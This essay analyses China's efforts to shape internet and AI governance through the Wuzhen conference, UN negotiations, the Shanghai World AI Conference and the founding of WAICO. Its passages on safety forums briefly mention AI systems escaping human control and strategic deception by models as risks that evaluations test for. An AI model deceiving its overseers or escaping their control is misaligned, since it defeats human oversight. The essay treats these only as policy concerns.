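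Hulvey's reading of the debate over the treaty's preamble is better evidence of persuasion. The United States proposed a line committing states to respect their human rights obligations. China replied that the text should also recognize the rights of states, including sovereignty, development and access to telecommunications. Burundi's delegate argued that states' rights were a human rights matter too, because member states are made up of people. The African Group took up the point, and the final treaty included language on it. Even here, some supporters had their own reasons, such as Cuba and Iran, which were under American sanctions that could cut them off from services.

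A majority of states proved much less useful for changing the technology. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei, backed by Chinese state carriers, proposed to the ITU that a new design called New IP replace the protocol that moves data across the internet. Critics feared it would help operators and governments control traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that maintains the present protocol, saw no need for New IP, and the ITU did not adopt it.

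Beijing prefers the ITU to the IETF for setting internet standards because governments lead the ITU, according to *Norm diffusion in cyber governance* (Chen and Gao, 2024). But a protocol is useless unless network operators around the world install it, and governments cannot make that happen by voting. Wuzhen did not help either, since the engineers who needed convincing worked elsewhere.

### The cybercrime convention

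The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024. The WIC's review calls it the first legally binding global agreement on the subject and claims that China "played a leadership role". China signed it in October 2025.

Russia led the push for a UN cybercrime convention. It had long rejected the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention and wanted a UN treaty in its place. In December 2019 it won a General Assembly vote to start drafting, by 79 to 60 with 33 abstentions. China voted in favour, while the United States and the EU countries voted against but later joined the negotiations and accepted the resulting treaty without a vote. The treaty changed international law in a way Beijing wanted, but it took Russian sponsorship and five years of UN negotiations.

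The convention has an article protecting its parties' sovereignty. The UN's treaty against organized crime has had a similar article since 2000, so the drafters did not need to borrow the idea from Wuzhen.

### The UN's review in December 2025

The clearest test of the Wuzhen conference's effect on institutions is what happened to its main rival, the Internet Governance Forum. The UN's World Summit on the Information Society set up the forum in Tunis in 2005 as an annual multistakeholder gathering. The forum makes no binding decisions and depended on temporary mandates for two decades. In 2016, the Internet Governance Project described Wuzhen as an attempt to create the Communist Party's answer to the forum.

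On 17 December 2025, the UN General Assembly concluded its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society with resolution 80/173, according to the ITU. The resolution makes the Internet Governance Forum permanent and renews commitments to close digital divides, according to *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, published by CADE, an alliance of civil society groups. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus and set the next review for 2035. China therefore did not block permanence for the forum that its Wuzhen conference was meant to rival.

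The review's preparation also favoured the multistakeholder side. In the preamble, the UN General Assembly (2025) welcomed contributions from the private sector, civil society and the technical and academic communities as well as governments. Many speakers praised the forum as an example of how the model works (Digital Watch's *Morning session*).

Still, the states that prefer governments in charge made some gains. Several delegations had significant reservations, and Digital Watch reports disagreement over sovereignty and models of governance. The RCC, a communications body of post-Soviet states, wrote that the document makes the forum permanent and "advocates for consolidating a multilateral approach to Internet governance". The Assembly also asked a group of UN agencies, whose secretariat is at the ITU, to write a road map for coordinating the UN's digital work. This gives intergovernmental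 bodies a task but no power over domain names.

A larger institutional change went against Beijing's preferred model. In 2016 the United States gave up its contractual oversight of ICANN and left it to run itself on the multistakeholder model instead of handing it to the UN. Washington had announced the plan in March 2014, eight months before the first Wuzhen conference. The change did address China's complaint about American control, and the WIC's review lists China's support for it among the decade's achievements.

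### Laws and the Russian precedent

Chinese influence would matter most to ordinary users if it shaped national laws. McKune and Ahmed compared restrictive measures in China and Russia and found that neither country consistently acted first. They date Russia's rules on storing personal data at home to September 2015 and China's Cybersecurity Law to June 2017. Russia's law requiring bloggers to identify themselves came in August 2014, before the first Wuzhen conference. China acted a few months earlier than Russia on encryption and on virtual private networks, which let users get round blocking. The two governments seem to have learned from each other. McKune and Ahmed suggest that each emboldened the other, but they do not trace any of these laws to the conference.

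They give the SCO much more weight than Wuzhen as a channel for spreading such practices. SCO members signed an agreement on information security in 2009 that drew heavily on Russian precedent. They proposed an international code of conduct to the UN in 2011 and again in 2015, but the General Assembly never adopted it. The SCO's anti-terrorism office also held exercises in the Chinese city of Xiamen in 2015 and 2017, where police from member states practised finding extremist posts and the people who wrote them. A Chinese forensics company supplied technology for the 2017 exercise and says it has trained people in all six original member states. Police forces that share databases, software and training with China have a much more direct reason to copy Chinese methods than ministers who hear a speech at Wuzhen.

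### What would have happened without Wuzhen

Much of the language people now associate with Wuzhen predates the conference. The declaration of the UN's 2003 Geneva summit already called for "multilateral, transparent and democratic" governance and described policy authority over internet matters as "the sovereign right of States". It also called for the full involvement of the private sector and civil society, which the Wuzhen draft left out. Chen and Gao trace China's promotion of cyber sovereignty to a 2010 white paper and a 2012 international conference in Budapest.

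Other channels that don't depend on an annual conference could also explain later changes. ITIF's *Writing the Rules* (2022) describes a Chinese strategy that works through the UN, the G20 and technical standards bodies. EU Cyber Direct, a European research project, also identifies funding for digital projects, coalition building and what it calls rhetorical adaptation, in which Beijing reinterprets norms that others have already accepted.

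Wuzhen added publicity and a name. McKune and Ahmed, who analysed Chinese writings, SCO documents and coverage of the first four conferences, found that internet sovereignty began to draw wide foreign attention in about 2014. They judged that it had emerged as a social norm, meaning a standard that many accept without a legal duty, but doubted that it could become law, because Beijing alone would decide which foreign content counts as interference. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice treated coercion as essential to unlawful intervention, and a critical news report doesn't coerce anyone. McKune and Ahmed concluded in 2018 that the Wuzhen process had "yet to take off internationally".

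Chen and Gao reached a similar view from different evidence, using documents from 2010 to 2023 and interviews in China in July 2023. They consider both China's ambition and its capability to transform cyber governance "modest", and note its strong preference for working through existing international forums. They studied what China promotes and how, but did not measure how many governments changed their policies in response.

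Neither study rules out a slow effect. Officials who hear the same terms every autumn may come to find them normal, and it would be hard to separate that effect from the influence of everything else they hear. So far, the safest estimate is that Wuzhen's own contribution is small. At the 2026 summit, Premier Li Qiang was still calling for a more equitable system of global internet governance (The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026)), much as Xi had in 2015.

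Some of the movement has been towards the multistakeholder model. The conference's ten-year review praises "multi-stakeholder participation" and cooperation with ICANN and the IETF. McKune and Ahmed mention a participant who thought by 2016 that Wuzhen was slowly moving towards that model. McKune and Ahmed were sceptical, because company executives had a mostly advisory role and civil society groups did not have even that. Beijing may have adopted the vocabulary to make its position harder to attack, which would fit EU Cyber Direct's account.

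### Friendly governments, the Chinese public and Western guests

Wuzhen probably helped Beijing most with friendly governments. It gives their ministers a regular meeting, contact with Chinese companies and occasionally a text to endorse. But most of these governments were already friendly, and the 2012 vote shows that the coalition existed before the conference. In a later paper, Hulvey argues that most states find sovereignty and cooperation through the UN familiar and worth supporting, but do not necessarily want China to lead an order built on them. This limits what a host can gain, since a government can vote for state authority over the internet and still resist Beijing's authority.

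The conference lets the Party tell Chinese readers that the world respects its approach. State media portrayed the early meetings as evidence of broad international agreement, but McKune and Ahmed say neither the proceedings nor the outcomes supported that. They report that Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, said in Wuzhen in 2015 that no government would be able to control what people know within its territory. The Chinese version of the official website instead had him predicting better machine translation and suggesting that governments could usefully analyse people's communications. This shows that Beijing wanted foreign guests to appear to endorse its approach, but not whether Chinese readers were persuaded.

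There is little sign that Western participants changed their minds. McCarthy reported in *Could China’s strict cyber controls gain international acceptance* that when China argued for sovereignty over cyberspace at a UN working group in September 2019, 27 countries responded by calling for a "free, open" cyberspace. DigiChina found that supporters of the two models hardly discussed anything of substance with each other in Wuzhen, where internet governance got no serious discussion. Beijing got photographs and some friendly quotations from Western executives, but most of their governments kept voting as before.

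## The World AI Conference in Shanghai

The World AI Conference began as a technology fair and is still partly one. Anadolu, Turkey's state news agency, counted the 2026 edition as the ninth since 2018. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a commentary in AI Frontiers, describes the conference as an "almost exclusively domestic event" before 2025, when a larger group of international visitors came.

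### From trade fair to state occasion

Beijing added the diplomacy in stages. By 2024 the conference included the High-Level Meeting, and Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening. About 1,000 foreign guests and representatives of international organizations, companies and universities attended that ceremony, according to China Daily. In 2025 the Foreign Ministry described a role for the conference that went beyond a trade fair's. Its spokesman said China wanted the conference to be a technology leader, an application showcase, an industry accelerator and a "governance council", CGTN (2025) reported.

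Xi Jinping attended for the first time in 2026. The conference ran from 17 to 20 July, starting the day after WAICO's founding agreement was signed. Kazakhstan's president, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also spoke at the opening. Shanghai's vice-mayor Chen Jie called the event "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector" (Shanghai Municipal Government, *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note*, 2026). Ten days before the opening, Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI, said China had built a platform for international cooperation "on the basis of the World AI Conference" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026).

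The attendance figures for 2026 come from the organizers. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, and 1,568 experts, of whom 432 (a little over a quarter) were foreign speakers. On the eve of the event, Anadolu reported over 140 forums, and the city's final count was nearly 160. About 80 countries and organizations attended the High-Level Meeting on governance. If the organizers counted both groups the same way, roughly a fifth of the official delegations attended the conference but not that meeting. The totals combine states and organizations and do not distinguish ministers from embassy staff.

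The conference is also still a trade fair. More than 1,100 companies exhibited, and the organizers estimated intended purchases at about 20 billion yuan. As at Wuzhen, a delegation can have good reasons to attend that are unrelated to who writes the rules.

### The documents of 2024 and 2025

The July 2024 conference produced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. Chinese coverage openly attributed the text to the city. China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) reported that the city "also released" the declaration, and *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub* (Jin and Qian, 2024) named Shanghai as the issuer too.

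The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's official English text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) opens with "We are fully aware", but the "we" evidently did not include foreign governments. China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024) quotes a line in which the drafters look forward to "positive responses from governments", which governments that had negotiated the text would already have given. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, wrote that the declaration extended the principles of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. The declaration was therefore a Chinese position, published at a conference that foreigners attended.

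The origin of the 2025 document is harder to establish. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) describes the 13-point plan as "published" by the conference on 26 July. That wording doesn't identify the drafter or show whether any foreign delegation saw the text beforehand. Li Qiang opened the conference that morning, and Xinhua published the full plan at 12:54, in *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Delegates cannot have negotiated 13 points in that time, so any negotiation must have taken place earlier. Neither the ministry nor Xinhua mentioned one when they introduced the plan.

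Outsiders understood the plan's origin in different ways. The AI Frontiers commentary treats it as China's plan, a rival to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In *Toward a Shared Future*, published by Kenya's public broadcaster, Biegon (2025) reported the "adoption" of a plan "led by China and supported by extensive international participation", which implies that somebody other than the host made a decision.

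The plan's first lines describe AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". This idea is appealing, but it also helps Beijing argue against export controls. It makes restricting exports of advanced chips look like withholding something that belongs to everyone, rather than ordinary prudence about a strategic technology with military uses. A delegate who accepts the description concedes part of the argument about export controls without the plan's introduction having to mention them.

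### The Chair's Statement of 2026

In 2026 the host chose a more modest form, the chair's statement. Diplomats commonly use this form when the parties could not agree on a joint text or did not try, and the chair sums up the meeting in its own name. Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said China had released the statement as the host, after "extensive consultations" and after summing up participants' views (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026* (2026)). The text has no signatories, and Lin did not claim that anyone had approved it.

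The English text, in Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), reads less modestly. It begins with what "the Conference" noted, recognized and stressed, then makes 15 points as "we". The organizers of the first Wuzhen conference had used the same collective voice in the draft that guests refused. In Shanghai, the organizers did not have to ask anyone, because a chair may publish a summary without the guests' consent.

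The chair's statement is an odd summary of the conference because it came out before most of the forums had met. MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) is time-stamped 06:16 GMT on 17 July, which was 2:16 p.m. in Shanghai on the first of four days. Chinese diplomats may well have consulted other governments in the preceding weeks, as chairs usually do.

Several passages also match the speech Xi gave that morning, printed in full in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026).

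| Xi's speech | Chair's Statement |
|---|---|
| "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" | "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response systems" |
| "ensure that AI is always under human control" | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| "the diversity of world civilizations or the uniqueness of cultures of different countries" | "the diversity of world civilizations and the uniqueness of national cultures" |

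Other governments may hold these views as well. Still, the simplest explanation of the overlap is that the same officials worked on both texts.

The organizers released three more documents and a collection of case studies. GlobeNewswire's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026), a press release from the conference committee, calls the three "global documents". One of them, an AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan, appears to be the plan that, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued with other government departments. If so, the press release presents a Chinese government programme as a global document. The other two documents cover AI ethics and how AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should connect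 to one another. The release does not name any government that agreed to either.

Later descriptions gave the Chair's Statement more authority than its form allows. Lin Jian said that it pooled "broad international consensus". KBC's *Global leaders back new framework for AI governance at Shanghai Summit* (2026) presented the 15 points as what "delegates" had urged and "participants" had advocated. IANS's *विश्व एआई सम्मेलन में वैश्विक एआई शासन के लिए 15-सूत्रीय 'शांगहाई घोषणा'* (2026), a Hindi article that China Media Group supplied to the Indian news agency, called it a "Shanghai Declaration" in the headline. By late August, Xinhua had published an essay in which Yao Xu of Fudan University described the 15 points as a new framework for global AI governance, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*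 (2026).

None of these writers had to invent anything, because "The Conference recognized" suggests that the delegates agreed. A ministry official in Nairobi who reads such a report has no easy way to learn that the delegates were never asked to agree.

### Development first, security seventh

The 15 points start with innovation, then cover industrial applications, open source, data, energy and jobs, with security risks at point 7. The document calls for giving "prominence" to cooperation on AI capacity-building, which means training, computing power and data for countries that lack them. It also describes the current distribution of power in AI as unfair.

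Some of the vocabulary is domestic. Point 2 recommends an "AI+" model, and AI Plus is the name of Beijing's own programme for spreading AI through the economy. It also refers to a future "token economy", where tokens are the units of text that language models process and companies bill for. Lin Jian grouped Xi's four observations under development, security, civilizations and governance. Those are also the subjects of the four global initiatives Xi has launched since 2021, so Xi fitted AI into his existing foreign policy programme.

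Two things that Beijing's critics would expect are less prominent. Sovereignty, the main theme of Wuzhen, is absent from the 15 points and appears only in the closing passage, among the principles of WAICO. The Chair's Statement also omits Xi's sharpest line, that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is a complaint about American export controls. It contains a much milder request to "preserve the stability" of supply chains and let companies from all countries compete fairly.

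It is unclear why the sharper line disappeared. A friendly government that also buys American chips might have asked for its removal during the consultations, in which case outsiders would have shaped the text. Or the drafters may have dropped it themselves because the text claims consensus and some guests would have publicly rejected the line. Either way, the guests had a little influence, since the host wrote more carefully in their name than in its own.

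The 15 points mention workers' rights and the equal rights of countries, but not human rights, civil society, government surveillance, censorship of what models may output, or military AI. Point 7 calls for monitoring and emergency response, but not for independent testing of the models. Outsiders cannot tell whether someone proposed these subjects and the host refused.

China is not alone in putting development first, though. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva two weeks before the Shanghai conference. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society Policy Institute reports that in more than 1,500 submissions to that meeting, most non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to capacity building (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). China's framing works partly because so many participants agree with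 it. If Brazil or Indonesia had written the Chair's Statement, its priorities might have been in much the same order.

### Hinton, Bengio and the safety forums

Western scientists have had some of the best speaking slots. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern AI, spoke at the opening of the 2025 conference. He compared advanced AI to a tiger cub, which is safe to keep as a pet only if its owner can be sure it will never want to kill him. Hinton thought governments would work together to prevent AI from taking control, since none of them wants that, but not on cyberattacks or deepfakes, where their interests conflict. He proposed an international network of institutes to study how to train AI to be benevolent, and argued that countries could share those techniques without revealing what makes their systems smart.

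The same week in Shanghai, Hinton, China's Andrew Yao and other scientists issued a joint statement through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers. They asked developers to show that their systems are safe before deploying them, and asked governments to agree on verifiable red lines.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework to coincide with the 2025 conference. It sets out a process for monitoring and managing the risks of the most advanced models. They also published an assessment of Chinese and foreign models based on the framework. The AI Frontiers commentary calls this a significant step, because earlier Chinese evaluations had paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception by AI systems or help with making weapons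 of mass destruction. The lab ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, noted that the risks studied and the methods used had moved closer to British and American work.

The conference also featured voluntary safety commitments by Chinese companies. Seventeen had signed an earlier version in December 2024 that closely followed the commitments AI developers made at that year's Seoul summit. The WAIC version put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek, which had signed the earlier one, did not sign it. According to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

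In 2026 Yoshua Bengio, another of the scientists behind modern AI, proposed three principles at a forum: mandatory safety verification, standardized risk management and a fair distribution of AI's gains. Paul Triolo, a colleague of Graylin's, argued on a panel for independent evaluators of AI models. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Lab, presented a system for testing models and agents throughout their development. Triolo thought China's safety community had developed a great deal since the year before.

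So the host let foreigners raise the risks of losing control of AI from prominent stages. This differs from Wuzhen, where supporters of the rival models hardly debated each other.

### Whether outside ideas reached the official texts

Xi's 2026 speech looks at first like a success for the scientists. He called for AI to remain "always under human control" and spoke of its "inherent and secondary risks". Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to the Asia Society report without attending the conference, sees an overlap between his remarks and Western worries about misaligned systems and misuse. Triolo called the passage groundbreaking and reports that a leading AI safety researcher joked that the comments "could have been written by me".

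The dates weaken that case. Xi's initiative of October 2023 had already called for AI to stay under human control, 21 months before Hinton spoke in Shanghai. The phrases "agile governance" and "tiered and category-based management" in point 7 of the Chair's Statement come from the same 2023 text. Hinton and his colleagues did not introduce the idea of human control, though they may have helped to keep it alive or given prestigious support to Chinese officials who already believed in it.

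Specific proposals have fared worse. The 2026 statement omits Hinton's network of institutes, verifiable red lines and Bengio's mandatory verification. Bengio's third principle, the distribution of gains, matches the official text, but Beijing had been saying that for years. His speech is very unlikely to have affected the statement, which was already public by early that afternoon.

Points 8 to 10 are the most likely to reflect outside influence. The drafters warn that frontier models could threaten finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport. They ask leading AI companies to install "necessary guardrails", call for clear limits on what agents may decide, and propose global crisis management and emergency response. A Western safety researcher would recognize most of these ideas. Xi's speech has nothing as specific.

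But there are other possible sources. Triolo describes a conference where people were already talking about Anthropic's Mythos model and how to control its release, and Chinese officials could see without a foreign guest's help that a model good at hacking could be used against Chinese power stations. Most of the "global leading" companies are also American, so Beijing gives up little by asking them to show prudence. Events, China's own researchers and foreign visitors all gave Beijing reason to make that request, and we can't tell from the text which of them mattered.

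Graylin is less optimistic than Triolo about what the officials mean. People close to China's regulators told him that "safety" in practice means security and control of information, including keeping AI output away from politically sensitive subjects. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so a guest and a host can easily agree on a sentence and mean different things by it. Graylin found that the laboratories mostly treat safety as complying with rules, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities, though it is gaining attention in some safety institutions. He thinks proposals to stop criminals or terrorists from misusing AI have a better chance. Several people also told him, unprompted, that they supported an international standard for safety evaluations, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

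Triolo and Graylin may both be right, since they were partly describing different people. Much of Triolo's account covers the safety institutes, while Graylin also reported on commercial laboratories and regulators. The AI Frontiers commentary falls somewhere between them. It finds real progress on risk testing but argues that China's policy puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety.

The firmest evidence of foreign influence is therefore in what Chinese laboratories do. Chinese companies borrowed from the Seoul commitments when writing their own, and the Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect, a British software tool. Neither change depended on a place in the Chair's Statement, or much on WAIC, since the companies' commitments dated from seven months before the 2025 conference and anyone can download Inspect. The conference gave researchers on both sides a reason to publish and a place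 to compare notes.

### Foreign guests in Chinese state media

Wu (2026), in *World AI Conference*, reported for the state broadcaster CGTN under the headline "Global guests praise establishment of WAICO". One guest, Golestan Radwan, the UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer, agreed that the world needs more cooperation on AI, but said "I think UN also has a lot to contribute" and offered her agency's help on environmental questions. She is not quoted praising WAICO. Danil Kerimi, who sits on an oversight committee at the UN's intellectual property agency, was warmer. He found Xi's offer of 5,000 training places for developing countries exciting, and said it was "a real number that will have to be met".

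CGTN seems to have quoted both accurately, so its headline is harder to object to than the remarks the Wuzhen website invented and attributed to Jimmy Wales. Viewers who watch to the end will also hear Radwan's reservation.

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) similarly merges the speeches of Guterres, the Kazakh president and the two prime ministers into one paragraph, so a reader cannot tell who said what. It reports that all four commended China's contribution and "echoed the initiatives and steps proposed by President Xi". The paragraph does not mention a project of his own that Guterres had been promoting in Geneva that month, a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power.

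The organizers used the scientists more subtly in their press release, which describes the talks by Bengio, the American computer scientist John Hopcroft and others, and then introduces the official documents with the words "Building on the consensus". Bengio had just asked for mandatory safety checks, and nothing in the release indicates that he had seen the NDRC's plan or agreed to it.

Other coverage relied on guests who were likely to be sympathetic. Science and Technology Daily's *Jointly Advancing AI for Shared Prosperity* (2026) turned to Luigi Gambardella, who heads an association that promotes digital ties between China and Europe. The state broadcaster's finance channel gathered foreign comments, including some from an official of the UN's industrial development agency, under the title "China's Proposal" (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026). Conference organizers elsewhere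 also quote their most satisfied visitors, but here the organizer is a government with a position on AI governance, so a quotation from a UN official or a European researcher becomes evidence for that position.

The day before the opening, a CCTV reporter asked about the claim that China was using the conference to win the support of developing countries and gain dominance in AI. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did not address the claim directly, but said that China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference" and would use the conference to build consensus (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026* (2026)).

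### The three tests applied to Shanghai

The host has close to full control over framing. Chinese officials wrote or issued every outcome document whose origin is known, and the 2025 plan follows the same pattern. The 2026 statement came out on the first day in language that matched Xi's speech, and guests had no procedure for amending it. The only visible restraint is that the host left Xi's complaint about national security out of the text it issued for everybody. Guests can say nearly anything they like from the stage, including that AI could escape human control, but the official text is produced separately from their speeches.

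WAIC has no members, so it is more open than WAICO will be. Companies, academics and safety organizations can attend, speak and publish alongside governments. Hundreds of foreigners did so in 2026, though the host decides whom to invite back.

The secretariat test has the clearest result. Chinese ministries and the city of Shanghai prepare WAIC. The Foreign Ministry released the Chair's Statement, the NDRC issued the development plan, and the city's foreign affairs office posted the 2024 declaration. Foreigners join panels and contribute to research papers, but none has an established place among the drafters.

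## How the World AI Cooperation Organization was formed and who joined

Unlike the Chair's Statement, WAICO's founding agreement required signatures, so governments that wanted to join had a chance to bargain over it first. It is hard to tell how much they bargained, because little of the preparation was public.

### From proposal to signature

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, at the opening of that year's conference in Shanghai. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that he said China was considering Shanghai for the headquarters. On 1 November, Xi Jinping promoted the proposal in Gyeongju, South Korea, at the summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes the United States and Japan. He hoped the organization would supply "public goods on AI" through cooperation on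 development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

Vladimir Putin backed the idea in talks with Xi in February 2026 (Interfax, 2026). According to a Caixin Global summary labelled as AI-generated, the project sped up after China and Zambia promoted AI training and capacity-building at UN headquarters in New York. In late May, though, Basu still described the proposal as light on administrative detail and wrote that developing countries had not backed it. On 17 June, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that preparations were accelerating and that all parties were welcome to join (Zhao, 2026).

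Wang and representatives of 28 other states signed the agreement in Shanghai a month later, on 16 July. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The next day, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative on AI governance. He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern the technology and that every nation needed to be included. His presence helped Beijing present WAICO as compatible with the UN, but the organization is outside the UN system and his attendance gave the UN no say in it.

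### Who wrote the agreement

The ministry's account of the ceremony does not mention who drafted the text or which governments commented on it. Some of the wording is at least eight months older than the signing. In Gyeongju, Xi had called for the "sound and orderly development" of AI and for it to be "beneficial, safe and fair". According to the ministry's summary, the agreement seeks "healthy, orderly development" in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". "Sound" and "healthy" are probably translations of the same Chinese word. The summary also includes "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy. The headquarters is in the city Li had suggested.

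China very probably wrote the first draft of the treaty, as the proposing state often does, though the other signatories may have changed it. Twenty-nine governments signed on the same day, so Beijing must have circulated a text beforehand. It did so quietly, since Reuters (2026) reported that no country had formally announced it would join until the day of the ceremony.

That evening Wang told Pakistan's foreign minister that China had promoted the organization together with "like-minded countries", according to *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與 促進AI國際合作全球治理* (吳, 2026). Beijing may have consulted these countries about the plan, and Russia is an obvious candidate, since Putin had endorsed it five months earlier. Interfax reports that the organization's functions include aligning technical standards more closely, making systems work with one another, and supporting open-source development. Moscow may have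 asked for some of these, but they all suit China's AI industry too, so the list is not enough to tell who proposed what.

The day after the signing, China's economic planning agency and Foreign Ministry called the signatories to a meeting in Shanghai. According to the planning agency's account, relayed in Yicai's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026), they discussed global governance, industrial cooperation and how to build and run the organization. The Chinese side presented its achievements in AI, proposed joint work for the members and then "fully" heard their views. Tallberg found a similar division of labour in the EU, where the chair prepares the proposals and the others react to them. Chinese ministries did the preparation because WAICO had no secretariat yet.

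It is unclear whether Beijing asked any Western government to help write the agreement. Wang's welcome in June was an invitation to join. In November, shortly before the next APEC summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the *People's Daily* that China hoped other countries, including the United States, would join WAICO (UA.News, *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, relaying the *South China Morning Post*). By then, 38 states had signed the agreement. A government that joins at this stage has to accept the existing wording or persuade the members to amend it.

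Western governments might have refused to take part in the drafting anyway. Basu points out that the diplomatic part of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan amounts to countering Chinese influence in international bodies, with no agenda of its own. At the start of 2026 the administration also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights online, and a forum that helps countries improve their cybersecurity. Beijing could reasonably have expected Washington to refuse, but that doesn't explain why Beijing would have left out Berlin or Ottawa, if it did.

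### The founding members

Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti (2026), published the names of all 29 original signatories. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, most of them through their ambassadors in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

| Region | Signed 16 July | Signed 30–31 July |
|---|---|---|
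| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |

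These add up to 37, but Wang spoke of 38 founding members on 12 August, Sytnik reports, and the Foreign Ministry repeated the figure in November. The 38th member is harder to identify.

No EU member state joined, though Serbia and Georgia, which have both applied to join the EU, did. Many of the other members have sided with China in these debates for years. Of the ten states that belonged to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization in 2025, all but India signed. But the members also include Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia and Senegal, which hold competitive elections, and Vietnam, Malaysia and Brunei, which dispute parts of the South China Sea with Beijing. These governments evidently thought that membership had few drawbacks, or was useful enough to justify the association with China.

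Sytnik suggests that WAICO might be useful because the UN gives 193 states a place to agree on principles but doesn't provide chips, cloud computing or rights to use models, whereas WAICO promises training, joint projects and help in matching suppliers with buyers. At the opening of the 2026 conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for practical results such as wider access to advanced models and computing power, according to Caixin Global's summary. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told Interfax that membership would help to promote Russian AI products in foreign markets.

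Besides the 5,000 training places, Xi offered AI cooperation centres with regional blocs such as ASEAN and the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to the same summary. The training was for developing countries in general, so a country may be able to get some of these benefits without joining. That would weaken them as a reason to join, but it would also limit Beijing's ability to use them to keep members in line.

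Seven of the eleven BRICS members are founders: China, Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran. Sytnik suggests a different reason why each of the other four stayed out. The United Arab Emirates had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and Saudi Arabia is building its AI industry through direct deals with American companies. Egypt seems to want to stay open to both Chinese and American offers. India wants to speak for the developing world itself and held a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Sytnik thinks that India could join if WAICO proves that its members have real influence over decisions, and that the question may come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

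Two other Asian governments were more cautious, by her account. Bangladesh chose observer status, which lets it attend without full membership, and Singapore was still considering its invitation in September. Thailand is in neither group of signatories, although its prime minister spoke at the conference the day after the ceremony.

### Kazakhstan and Pax Silica

Kazakhstan became a founder of WAICO in July 2026, a month after it officially joined Pax Silica, which aims to protect the supply of semiconductors and computing hardware from dependence on China. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev went further than most founders in supporting WAICO. He praised China's leadership in setting it up, Xinhua reported, and offered to host its regional office for Central Asia, according to Caixin Global. He also argued that AI governance should cover the whole supply chain from semiconductors to ethics,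 which would extend WAICO's work into areas that Pax Silica covers.

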